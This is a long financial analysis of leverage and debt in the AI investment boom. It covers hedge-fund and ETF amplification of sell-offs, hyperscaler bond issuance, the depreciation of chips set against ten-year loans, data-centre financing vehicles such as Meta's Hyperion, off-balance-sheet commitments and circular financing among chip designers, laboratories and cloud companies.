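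In *Are Concerns About Leveraged ETFs Overblown?* (2014), the economists Ivan Ivanov and Stephen Lenkey found that money flowing into and out of these funds offset much of the rebalancing. In the $100 million fund above, $5 million of new money after the 5% fall would cancel the sale, because it would require another $10 million of exposure, the amount the fund would otherwise sell. This offset lasts only while investors keep buying after losses.

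Dealers who have sold options can be forced to trade in the same direction as the market. The IMF estimates that trading in options on the main American indices and ETFs has grown to nearly 80% of the volume in the underlying market, up about 60 percentage points from a decade ago. In normal times, dealers' hedging often steadies prices, because many of them buy when prices fall and sell when they rise. A shock that makes investors rush to buy protection can reverse this, so that dealers sell as prices fall.

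### The sell-off of summer 2024

In early August 2024, leverage turned fairly ordinary news into a brief global fall in share prices. Many investors had borrowed in yen, where interest rates were close to zero, and bought assets elsewhere, including American technology shares. On 31 July the Bank of Japan raised its interest rate to about 0.25%, and two days later weak American employment figures led to fears of a recession. The yen rose, which made the loans more expensive to repay. An investor who borrowed ¥1.6 billion at 160 yen to the dollar received $10 million. At 143 yen to the dollar, the investor needed $11.2 million to repay the same debt, a loss of 12% of the loan before counting any change in share prices.

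Investors sold shares and bought yen to repay their loans, which pushed the yen up again. On 5 August Japan's Nikkei 225 index lost 12.4%, its largest one-day fall since 1987, and the VIX briefly passed 65. Part of that spike came from dealers quoting wider bid-ask spreads on options in thin early trading. The S&P 500 fell only 3% that day. The Nikkei rose 10% the next day, and American shares recovered their losses within a few weeks.

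The Bank of England believes the sell-off "substantially amplified" volatility through mechanisms similar to the daily rebalancing of leveraged ETFs. No major lender failed, and payments and bank lending continued, so the episode fell far short of the definition of systemic risk. But the trigger was small and the news soon improved. The leveraged investors did not face months of falling profits, as they might after a serious disappointment about AI.

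### What the records miss

**Reporting delays** matter because funds can change their positions much faster than they report them. Situational Awareness's crisis developed within about a month. A quarterly filing for the end of June, due up to 60 days later, could have reached regulators after the fund had sold its portfolio. Since December 2023, a rule has also required reports within 72 hours when a large hedge fund suffers extreme losses or sharp increases in margin, but these still arrive after the trouble has started.

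**Splitting positions among brokers** can hide a fund's total debt from all its lenders. The classic case is Archegos, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang and collapsed in March 2021. It used swaps with several banks to build about $160 billion of exposure on some $36 billion of capital. Each bank could see only its own contracts. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. As a family office, Archegos also did not have to file Form PF. A supervisor can add up several banks' reports only if it has authority over all of them or the other supervisors share their data.

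Offshore funds make borrowing harder to measure. The IMF notes that they increasingly borrow against euro area government bonds, and that the euro area publishes no totals comparable to the American ones. A fund could therefore borrow against Korean chip shares in London and against Italian bonds in Paris, with no public record linking the two loans.

The hedge fund industry disputes that the gaps are serious. Daniel Austin of the Alternative Investment Management Association, a trade body, rejected the IMF's claim of limited transparency, saying "There is already sufficient transparency" (quoted in Finadium's *AIMA pushes back on IMF hedge fund transparency claims*). He is partly right, because regulators see much more than they publish. But the Bank of England had to rely on supervisory and market intelligence for its most important July findings on AI shares. Outsiders could have checked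 those findings if there had been a published series on equity borrowing by sector.

### Are these amounts too small to matter?

Hedge funds hold only about 5% of the assets of non-bank financial institutions, according to *IMF：对冲基金快速扩张或放大市场风险* (Liu 2026). Leveraged ETFs are little more than 1% of the size of ordinary ones. Pension funds, index funds and households with no debt against their shares own most AI stock. When Situational Awareness got into trouble, its investors took the losses and the banks apparently got their money back. Christian Lundblad, a finance professor at the University of North Carolina, told an IMF discussion that losses are "part of the game" (Peck). Hedge funds can also steady markets by buying what others want to sell.

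These comparisons show that leveraged investors are small relative to the stock of shares, but prices depend on who is trading on a given day. During a sell-off, a hedge fund that must sell 1% of a company by the evening may move its share price substantially, while an index fund that owns 10% and does not trade has no effect. The ten largest hedge funds also account for more than a third of the industry's gross exposure, up from 20% a decade ago, so trouble at one or two of them could matter more than one would expect from the 5% figure.

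The small size of leveraged equity positions is a better argument against a crisis confined to the stock market than against one that spreads beyond it. Judging by 2024 and July 2026, leverage can make a fall in AI shares faster and deeper without damaging the financial system. The stronger reason for concern is that the same hedge funds also hold government bonds bought with money borrowed from the same few banks. To judge that risk, a committee needs to know how much cash each large fund could raise without selling bonds and how much the banks would lose if several funds failed together, as well as the size of the funds' equity positions.

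## Measuring AI companies' borrowing and their ability to repay

A company that borrows to build a data centre spends the money on buildings, cables and chips. It has to repay its lenders from what those earn or from its other profits, whereas a hedge fund can cut its debts within days by selling shares. Until 2025 the largest AI companies seldom had to worry about repaying such loans, because they paid for most of their building with cash from their own businesses.

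Borrowing changes who loses money if AI investments lose value. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and turns out to be worth $4 billion. If its owner paid cash, shareholders lose $6 billion and nobody defaults. If the owner is a small developer that put up $2 billion and borrowed $8 billion, shareholders lose their $2 billion and lenders lose $4 billion. A cloud company with large profits elsewhere would still repay the same loan in full, so lenders' risk depends heavily on which companies are borrowing.

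Many borrowers also need new loans to repay old ones, so they can get into trouble when lenders lose confidence and cut back credit, even if their data centres are full. In November 2025 Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that if AI came to need much more debt, leverage in the sector could increase, "and so could the losses if sentiment toward AI shifts" (quoted in Treasury Today).

### Outstanding debt and new borrowing

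Lenders today could lose at most the debt outstanding, and new borrowing shows how fast that amount is growing. The hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that they still accounted for a small part of the market at the end of 2025. The gap between outstanding and new debt was even wider for high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue.

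| US bond market | AI share of outstanding debt, end of 2025 | AI share of new bonds, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade (five hyperscalers) | 3% | Over 15%, to early May |
| High yield (all AI issuers) | 1% | 41%, to June, excluding refinancing |

Hyperscalers' share of outstanding bonds rises slowly even when their share of new bonds is high. Suppose a market has $10 trillion of bonds and hyperscalers owe 3% of it, or $300 billion. Over a year, companies sell $2 trillion of new bonds, and hyperscalers sell 15% of them. In the same year, $1 trillion of old bonds mature, including $10 billion from hyperscalers. Hyperscalers then owe $590 billion out of $11 trillion, or 5.4%. After another year like that, they owe 7.3%.

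AI debt has grown quickly since July, when its modest total reassured the FPC. In November, the Fed estimated public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion and counted over $680 billion of new debt in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same securities, but if their coverage is similar, well over half of the outstanding debt is less than a year old, and little of the total has been outstanding during a downturn.

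### Why the estimates for 2026 differ

In November the Bank of England put hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales at more than $305 billion for 2026, over twice the 2025 amount, Morningstar reported. The Fed's figure of $680 billion is more than double that, although it covers only the months to October.

EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) collects several other estimates, including one of about $368 billion for all investment-grade AI bonds. US News' *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* gives the bank's June forecast. The highest figure comes from EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

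| Estimate | What it counts | Period | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Hyperscalers' investment-grade borrowing | 2026 | 240 |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds | 2026 | Over 305 |
| Market estimate in EconoTimes | All investment-grade AI bonds | 2026 | About 368 |
| Morgan Stanley | AI-related debt worldwide | 2026 | Over 570 |
| Federal Reserve | Advanced-computing debt | To October 2026 | Over 680 |
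| Forecast in EconoTimes | AI-linked borrowing | 2026 | Over 800 |

The figures mostly rise as the definition widens. The $368 billion figure includes investment-grade borrowers outside the hyperscalers, such as chipmakers, which the $305 billion figure leaves out. Most of the further increase to $680 billion probably comes from high-yield bonds, structured credit (securities backed by a pool of assets or loans) and project finance (debt that lenders expect to be repaid from one project's income). These comparisons are approximate because different analysts compiled the figures. The two highest figures are consistent, because $680 billion in ten months is a rate of about $816 billion a year.

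The Fed also includes private securities sold under Rule 144A, which allows companies to offer bonds to large institutions without a full public registration. It leaves out private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of the US Securities Act, which companies negotiate directly with a few investors. This omission is serious because private lending is growing quickly. The OECD estimated that private credit's share of AI investment finance rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

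The Bank's 8% share of investment-grade issuance is lower than the Fed's 31% mostly because the Bank divides by a larger market. The Bank's figures imply a market of about $3.8 trillion (305/0.08). The Fed's share covers only investment-grade debt of non-financial companies, so its market can't be calculated from the $680 billion. Using the market estimate of $368 billion instead implies a market of about $1.2 trillion (368/0.31). On these figures, the Fed's percentage is 3.9 times the Bank's because the AI total is about 1.2 times as large and the market is about a third of the size.

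The 8% figure is more useful for an insurer deciding how to spread its money across all corporate bonds, while the Fed's 31% is better for judging how far AI has changed borrowing by ordinary companies.

### Forecasts of capital spending

Future borrowing depends on how much the hyperscalers build. When the Bank of England published its December 2025 report, analysts expected these companies to spend less than $600 billion on capital investment in 2028. By July 2026 they forecast over $1 trillion.

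When planned spending rises, the need for outside money rises by a larger percentage. Suppose the hyperscalers can pay for $550 billion of investment from their own cash in 2028. Spending $600 billion would leave a gap of $50 billion, while spending $1 trillion would leave a gap of $450 billion, so a two-thirds increase in spending makes the gap nine times as large. Some of the extra spending should bring in revenue that would narrow the gap, but the companies have to pay for construction before that revenue arrives.

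AI companies can raise part of the money they need by selling shares. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026, and the Bank expected other hyperscalers to follow. Share sales make lenders safer because shareholders take losses first. But Morgan Stanley estimated that debt could still provide more than half of the outside finance that data centres need between 2026 and 2028.

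The companies could also build less. That would protect their own lenders but hurt chipmakers and data-centre developers, some of which have borrowed expecting orders to continue.

### Tests of ability to repay

Free cash flow is the cash a company generates from its operations minus its capital spending. Analysts also compare debt with EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) and calculate interest cover, which is operating profit divided by the interest bill. These measures can give conflicting results for a long time during a building boom, as in the accounts of an invented cloud company that pays 5% interest on its year-end debt and borrows whatever it needs in years 2 and 3.

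| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 140 | 165 | 190 |
| Depreciation | 25 | 45 | 80 |
| Cash from operations | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Capital spending | 80 | 150 | 220 |
| **Free cash flow** | **40** | **−10** | **−60** |
| Debt at year-end | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| **Debt/EBITDA** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.6** |
| **Interest cover** | **46** | **40** | **18** |

Free cash flow gives the earliest warning of the three ratios, turning negative in year 2 while the other two still look excellent. It is also the easiest to misread. In year 3 the company could repay all its debt in 18 months by cutting its capital spending to $80 billion, roughly enough to replace what wears out, but only if customers keep paying for the data centres it already has.

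The Bank of England reports that the five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow is falling and that analysts expect it to fall further. Its measure is "unlevered", meaning that it excludes interest payments, so cash flow after interest would be lower. The Bank concluded that the companies increasingly depend on being able to refinance on good terms.

The ratios based on earnings are much more reassuring. Lichtenberg quotes Fed governor Michael Barr as expecting the debt of the seven largest AI companies to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, although EconoTimes reports that it had already done so by the middle of the year. The seven companies' accounts for their 2025 financial years add up to EBITDA of roughly $750 billion and operating profit of roughly $600 billion. Their debt is a little more than one year's EBITDA, whereas companies bought by private equity firms often owe five or six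 times theirs. If the average interest rate is 4.5%, interest comes to $36 billion a year, which operating profit covers about 17 times.

The group would remain solvent even if its EBITDA fell by 30% and its debt doubled. Its debt would then be 3 times EBITDA, and its interest cover would be about 5. An AI crisis is therefore unlikely to start with an outright default by one of the richest hyperscalers.

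The companies behind the combined figures differ widely, though. Nvidia owed less than a tenth of its annual EBITDA in 2025, while Oracle owed around four times its own. Nvidia's earnings also come largely from other companies in the group, so a cut in their spending on construction would reduce the group's combined earnings just when lenders were worried about repayment. The ratios also leave out future leases and guarantees.

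Credit ratings are also reassuring. The Bank reported that most of the hyperscalers were rated AA− or above, within a few steps of the top rating, and that investors had readily bought their bonds. But ratings agencies can be slow to react. WorldCom kept its investment-grade rating until about ten weeks before it went bankrupt in July 2002.

Spreads react faster, but the spread on an ordinary Microsoft or Amazon bond mostly reflects the chance that the entire company fails. The company would repay from all its profits, so investors can accept a narrow spread even if they consider its data centres a poor investment. Debt that depends on one data centre or one developer gives better evidence about AI, but much of it is in private markets, where outsiders can't see the price.

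### Ten-year debt and short-lived chips

AI chips may stop earning money long before a typical bond matures. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6% for ten years and spends it all on chips. The chips earn $2.2 billion a year after electricity and other running costs, and the company uses all of it to pay interest and reduce the debt.

| The chips earn for | Debt left at the end | Annual earnings needed to clear the debt by then |
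|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $3.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 5 years | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 6 years | None, with $1.2 billion to spare | $2.0 billion |

Two more years of useful life turn a large loss into a profit. The example is optimistic because it assumes that old chips earn as much as new ones. If the earnings start at $2.2 billion and decline by 15% a year, the company still owes $3.3 billion after six years.

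Most companies would also repay more slowly. Ten equal annual payments would be about $1.36 billion each, leaving $6.7 billion outstanding after four years. With a standard corporate bond, the full $10 billion stays outstanding until the bond matures. The lender's safety then depends on how the company used the rest of its earnings. If the company saved them, it can make up much of the difference, but if it bought more chips, the lender's safety depends on those chips too.

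Shorter loans would remove the mismatch, but a four-year loan requires payments of $2.9 billion a year from chips that earn $2.2 billion. Lenders in the deepest bond markets also prefer long maturities, according to the Bank of England. AI debt has tended to run for more than ten years, and most of it has paid for buildings rather than chips. Buildings last longer, but a building without the power supply or cooling for the newest chips can lose much of its value early. The problem is likely to grow, as JP Morgan estimates that AI chips will need over $2 trillion of funding over the next five years.

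The evidence on how long chips last is mixed. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. The same month, Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. These assumptions affect reported profits but not cash. Depreciation on $100 billion of chips is $25 billion a year over four years but $16.7 billion a year over six, so a longer assumed life also improves interest cover. EBITDA excludes depreciation, so it makes any company whose equipment wears out quickly look stronger than it is. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

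The Bank of England cites shortages and continuing demand for older chips as evidence that chips have longer useful lives. Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI processors were fully in use. Rental prices have moved both ways. Amazon cut the price of some Nvidia-based computing by up to 45% in June 2025, then raised the price of some reserved capacity by about 15% in January 2026.

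Nvidia now brings out a new generation of chips about once a year, which could shorten the useful lives of older ones. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, joked in March 2025 that once the latest chips were shipping in volume, nobody would be able to give the previous ones away. A shortage of electricity could also shorten chips' lives, because the owner of a data centre that can't get a larger grid connection may replace working chips with ones that do more computing per watt.

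Vahdat's evidence supports a long physical life for chips, but it is weaker support for long loans, because a chip still running after eight years could be earning very little. Four to six years of good earnings seems a safer assumption for a lender, and the high rents charged during a shortage are a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

### Whether AI borrowing crowds out other borrowers

AI companies are now borrowing enough that they could plausibly crowd out other borrowers, who would have to pay more or be unable to borrow at all. Barclays forecast $240 billion of borrowing by hyperscalers, while the six largest US banks usually issue $150–170 billion of senior debt in a year. JP Morgan expected technology to overtake those banks as the largest sector in the US investment-grade market by the end of 2026. In the November report, the Bank of England found that hyperscalers, chipmakers and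 data-centre operators were together borrowing more than the British government.

*AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports a similar comparison by JP Morgan. The ratio is weak evidence of crowding out because it would rise if the US Treasury shifted its borrowing from long-term bonds to short-term bills, even if AI companies borrowed no more than before.

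Better evidence would be wider spreads for other companies, or bond sales they had to shrink or cancel. In July the Bank found little sign of either. Spreads were narrow, and companies had sold about as many investment-grade bonds in sterling and euros as in previous years. Investors evidently wanted more highly rated debt than the market had supplied.

That could change abruptly because many bond funds and insurers limit how much they hold from one company or sector. New bonds sell easily until these investors reach their limits, after which they may stop buying at almost any reasonable price. High-yield borrowers would probably be affected first, since their market is smaller and AI companies already account for a large part of new borrowing in it.

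Spreads can also miss one form of crowding out. Suppose a government bond yields 4.5% and a manufacturer pays a spread of 0.8 percentage points, so it borrows at 5.3%. If heavy AI borrowing pushes up interest rates generally and the government yield rises to 4.7%, the manufacturer pays 5.5% but its spread is unchanged. By November the Bank of England thought AI investment might be one of the causes of higher real interest rates.

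### The telecoms precedent

According to 樊, the Fed's comparison with the telecoms boom is about the pace of investment. Lenders' losses also depend on who borrowed, whether customers arrived, and how long the equipment lasted.

The largest AI borrowers are financially stronger than the telecoms companies of the 1990s, many of which were new and had little profit when they borrowed. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, owed about $12 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom owed about $41 billion when it went bankrupt six months later. Microsoft and Alphabet have little in common with either company. The developers and specialist cloud companies that now borrow in the high-yield and private markets are more like those telecoms companies.

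Demand also looks stronger than it did in the telecoms boom. Telecoms executives in the late 1990s often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T showed in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that it was roughly doubling each year. By common estimates, only a few per cent of the new fibre was carrying traffic when the boom ended. AI companies, by contrast, are short of chips. But the shortage shows only that demand exceeds today's capacity, and lenders need demand to exceed the capacity that companies will have built by 2028.

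The equipment makes the comparison with telecoms less favourable for AI. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, and engineers found ways to send far more data through the same strands. That worsened the glut at first, but companies that bought networks cheaply out of bankruptcy could still use them when online video arrived. If demand for AI arrived five years late, the buildings and grid connections might still be valuable, but many of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives. Lenders who seized the chips after a default could recover less than the telecoms bondholders did.

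## Tracing off-balance-sheet commitments and circular financing

The big AI companies' debt ratios look reassuring partly because accounting rules do not count many of their obligations, such as future leases and guarantees, as debt. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that these off-balance-sheet commitments had grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). To assess them, a committee has to look at how individual deals work and who would pay if they failed.

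### How a data-centre deal works

Many deals put the data centre and its debt into a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle. If the vehicle fails, its lenders can seize the data centre, but they can claim only what the owners have promised from the owners themselves.

Suppose a cloud company wants a data centre whose buildings and power supply cost $10 billion. At the costs estimated in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), that would pay for a site of about 770 megawatts. The cloud company will buy the chips itself, for about another $20 billion.

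1. **The owners set up the vehicle.** An infrastructure fund puts in $0.8 billion and the cloud company $0.2 billion.
2. **The cloud company signs a lease.** It agrees to pay $850 million a year for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total.
3. **The cloud company guarantees part of the value.** If it leaves after four years and the data centre sells for less than $6.5 billion, it will pay the difference.
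4. **The vehicle borrows $9 billion.** At 6% over 20 years, equal repayments come to $785 million a year, which leaves $65 million of the rent for the owners.
5. **The bank that arranged the loan sells it.** Life insurers buy $7 billion of senior debt, which the vehicle repays first. A private credit fund buys $2 billion of junior debt, which pays more interest but takes losses first.

The vehicle has leverage of 10, yet the cloud company reports none of the $9 billion as its own debt. US accounting rules would require the company to include the vehicle in its accounts only if the company both controlled the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and had a significant share in the vehicle's gains or losses.

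The lease goes on the cloud company's balance sheet when it starts, which may be years after signing. Even then, the company counts only the first four years of rent unless it is reasonably certain to renew. Discounted at 5%, four years of rent come to $3.0 billion and 20 years to $10.6 billion. The company records a liability for the guarantee only if it thinks it will probably have to pay.

### Who loses if the tenant leaves

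After four years the vehicle still owes $7.9 billion, of which $5.9 billion is senior debt and $2 billion is junior debt. If the cloud company does not renew, the losses depend on what the data centre sells for and whether the company can honour its guarantee.

| Sale price, $ billion | Tenant pays | Owners receive | Junior lender loses | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
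| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4, with the tenant bankrupt | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

In the second row, the junior lender loses nearly half its money, but the guarantee isn't triggered because the price is still above $6.5 billion. In the third row, the tenant might well leave, because paying $2.5 billion under the guarantee costs less than the $3.4 billion rent for another four years in a building it no longer needs.

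The senior lenders lose money only if the tenant also fails, so their debt is fairly safe when the tenant is Microsoft and much riskier when it is a young AI laboratory, even if the buildings are identical.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta used a similar structure in October 2025 for Hyperion, its data-centre campus in Louisiana. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street*, the investment firm Blue Owl invested about $3 billion for 80% of the project, and Meta kept 20% in return for the $1.3 billion it had already spent. A vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion. On those figures, the project's leverage was about 7.

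Meta will start paying rent in June 2029, under the first of five four-year leases. *The coming debt deluge?*, by MBI Deep Dives, explains that Meta can leave at the end of any lease, but a residual-value guarantee, a promise about what the buildings will be worth when it leaves, covers the first 16 years of operations. *Study*, by the investment newsletter findvalue23, lists two further promises. Meta must pay rent from 2029 even if construction is late, although it gets credits in return, and it must cover any costs above 105% of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the project's owners and lenders would bear only the first $1.35 billion of an overrun.

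Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee was what attracted lenders. Meta could have to pay up to $28 billion under it, slightly more than the vehicle borrowed. The guarantee in the invented deal left the junior lender exposed to a moderate fall in value, but at Hyperion, Meta bears nearly all of that risk as long as it stays solvent. In economic terms, Meta has therefore borrowed most of the money itself.

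The ratings agency S&P took much the same view. It rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta, because Meta's lease obligations support them, according to High Yield Harry's *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. The bonds still paid 6.58% interest, about a percentage point more than Meta paid on its own long-term bonds that month. Their price soon rose to 110 cents on the dollar, cutting the yield for new buyers to below 6%.

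### What the $3 trillion and $4 trillion estimates include

The Fed and the Bank of England both published totals for such commitments in November 2026.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $3 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |
| Companies in both totals | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Other companies | Broadcom, Nvidia | SpaceX |
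| Existing debt | Left out | Included |
| Leases | Over $1 trillion, not yet started | Included |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $2 trillion | Included, along with backup credit facilities |

The purchase contracts that the Fed counts are "take-or-pay", meaning the buyer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The Fed reports more than $800 billion of debt separately, and adding this debt brings its total close to the Bank's. The match is partly coincidence, because the two totals cover different lists of companies.

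EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes the $4 trillion as obligations that could create exposure. Lichtenberg reports that Barr called the Fed's figure a "potential maximum nominal value". Neither figure is a forecast of losses. A nominal total adds up payments due over decades without discounting them. Rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although $12.5 billion invested today at 5% interest would cover it.

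The companies also get something for most of this money, such as the use of a building or chips. A guarantee may never cost them anything. If a company guarantees up to $100 billion, has a 5% chance of paying, and would pay half the maximum on average if it did, its expected loss is $2.5 billion.

Many of the commitments in the Fed's $3 trillion total are for future operating costs, which ordinary companies also have and do not count as debt. Adding the full $3 trillion to the seven companies' debt would therefore unfairly make them look about as indebted as a private equity buyout, with debt of about five years' EBITDA instead of about one.

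*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings. It found $1.14 trillion of leases that had not started, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies, which was only about 4% of the total. The biggest items included $329 billion of future leases at Microsoft and $707 billion of contracts at Alphabet, some of which are for energy and media content.

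On this evidence, hyperscalers face much more risk from their own over-ordering than from other companies' failures. Lenders still have reason to worry, because a company that has promised to buy chips and rent buildings can't protect its cash by suddenly cutting investment.

The guarantees are also growing quickly. In August 2026, after the date of the Fed's data, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay what it owed. The guarantee takes effect as the leases start and shrinks over 20 years. Including it nearly doubles Cape Fear's total for guarantees, to $220 billion.

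Future leases seem to have grown quickly too. The ratings agency Moody's counted $662 billion of leases that had not yet started at five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). That was 113% of the companies' adjusted debt. The Fed's figure of more than $1 trillion came six months later, though it covers two more companies.

### Where double counting arises

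In the invented deal, the cloud company has promised $3.4 billion of rent and up to $6.5 billion under its guarantee. It could owe both if the building became worthless, so the most it could owe is $9.9 billion. Meta also adds the two amounts for Hyperion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The vehicle's $9 billion of debt should not be added to this total, because the rent repays that debt. Including it would give $18.9 billion of "exposure" to a building that cost $10 billion.

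Adding the Fed's $3 trillion to its estimate of $1.1 trillion in public debt for advanced computing would also count some obligations twice, because some of that debt belongs to developers whose tenants' leases are already in the $3 trillion.

Supply chains create another overlap. If Alphabet orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of components to make them, the Fed's method counts $13 billion of commitments. Both commitments are real, but a single fall in demand for the chips would put both at risk.

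Double counting matters a great deal if a committee wants to know how much investors could lose in total, but less if it wants to know how far losses could spread, because the developer's debt and the tenant's lease are separate claims that could both go unpaid.

### Circular financing among three companies

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products, directly or through another company. Suppose a chip designer, an AI laboratory and a cloud company make three deals.

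1. The chip designer buys 10% of the laboratory for $10 billion, which values the laboratory at $100 billion.
2. The laboratory agrees to pay the cloud company $5 billion a year for four years of computing.
3. The cloud company shows lenders this $20 billion contract and borrows $8 billion. It adds $2 billion of its own and buys $10 billion of chips from the chip designer.

The designer has its $10 billion back as revenue. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, it reports a $6 billion profit. Investors who expect that profit every year and pay 25 times earnings will add $150 billion to its market value. The laboratory can use its $100 billion valuation to raise more money, and the cloud company can use its contract to borrow more. If a later investor pays a higher price for the laboratory's shares, US accounting rules allow the designer to report a gain on its stake.

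So far, nobody outside the three companies has paid for any AI. The new money has come from the cloud company's lenders and shareholders.

After two years the laboratory has spent the $10 billion. If revenue from its own users exceeds its other costs by at least $5 billion a year, it can pay for the rest of the contract and the financing has worked. If it doesn't, and nobody else invests, all three companies get into financial trouble together.

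| Company | Apparent strength at the start | Loss if the laboratory fails after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | $10 billion of sales and a 10% stake | The $10 billion stake and repeat orders |
| AI laboratory | A $100 billion valuation | Nearly all its market value |
| Cloud company | A $20 billion contract | $10 billion of expected revenue |

If the cloud company has repaid half its loan, it still owes $4 billion. Its chips might sell for only $2 billion in a weak market, and if it has no other assets, its lenders would lose the other $2 billion. An investor who had lent to one company and bought shares in the other two would be much less diversified than they appeared.

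Real arrangements are similar but have more parties. Nvidia owns shares in the cloud company CoreWeave and sells it chips, and CoreWeave borrows against those chips. In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until early 2032 in a $6.3 billion deal, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and supply its computing capacity. The Fed's November report uses the term "circular financing" for cases where chip designers hold shares in their customers and also guarantee the resale value of the chips those customers borrow against, as 樊 explains.

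### When supplier finance becomes fragile

Supplier finance is much older than AI. General Motors set up a lending arm in 1919 to help dealers and drivers buy its cars, and many makers of aircraft and farm machinery lend to customers. Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan, in *Trade Credit* (1997), found that suppliers lend to businesses that have trouble borrowing from banks. Suppliers may know their customers better than banks do and can resell repossessed goods more easily.

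Some of these advantages apply to AI. A chip designer knows which laboratories use their computing power well, and during a shortage it can find another buyer for unused chips. It also has a strong reason to choose carefully when it invests its own profits, because it loses the money if the laboratory fails. Although the financing is circular, it funds data centres that people use.

Financing customers is riskier for AI companies than for carmakers because AI companies have few customers, all of whom depend on the same market. A carmaker with a million borrowers can absorb the defaults of the few who lose their jobs in a normal year. If a chip designer has financed five laboratories, several could fail at once, putting large numbers of unwanted chips onto the second-hand market at the same time.

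Guarantees make circular financing riskier. Suppose a chip designer sells $10 billion of chips and guarantees lenders that the chips will be worth at least $4 billion after three years. If demand falls and the chips fetch only $2 billion, the designer has to pay the $2 billion difference while its own sales are falling. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, because the guarantor is least able to pay when lenders are most likely to need the money.

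In 1998 Lucent, an American telecoms equipment maker, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young network company that bought its equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, during the dot-com crash, when Lucent's other customers were also cutting their orders. Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was, so it could absorb far larger losses, but its customers' fortunes are just as closely linked.

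The best test of a circular deal is whether the customer could pay the supplier with revenue from its own users if the supplier stopped investing in it. PREA Quarterly (2026), a magazine for property investors, describes the danger as "growth collateralizes more growth". The analyst Advait Arun told the magazine that this risk remained, although large bond deals such as Hyperion had eased his earlier worry about many AI loans coming due at once.

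### Who holds the debt

Private credit is lending to companies by funds and other non-banks, through loans that do not trade on public markets. The Financial Stability Board, an international coordinator of financial regulators, put the market at $1.5–2 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Only part of that is for AI. Chicago Booth puts private credit for AI at about $200 billion but stresses that this is an estimate. It also reports that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets.

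According to the Fed, life insurers, funds that buy high-yield bonds, and private lenders such as business development companies hold the riskier debt and equity from data-centre deals. The damage from a loss depends on whether the holder has borrowed and whether its investors can demand their money back.

Pension funds invest in private credit funds and usually commit their money for years, so they can't start a run on those funds by suddenly withdrawing it. Losses reach the pension funds' members or sponsoring employers slowly.

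Twenty-year debt suits life insurers because they owe their customers money over similar periods. But 樊 reports that in November the Fed found life insurers' own leverage historically high.

**Business development companies** are American funds that lend to smaller companies, often with individuals' savings. Many let investors withdraw a total of only about 5% of the fund each quarter. The limit reduces forced sales, but it can also encourage investors to ask for their money early. The funds' prices had fallen by November 2026, and investors were withdrawing more than they were putting in.

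Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of Hyperion's bonds. Asset managers such as BlackRock mostly invest other people's money, so any losses on the bonds would fall on savers, insurers and pension funds.

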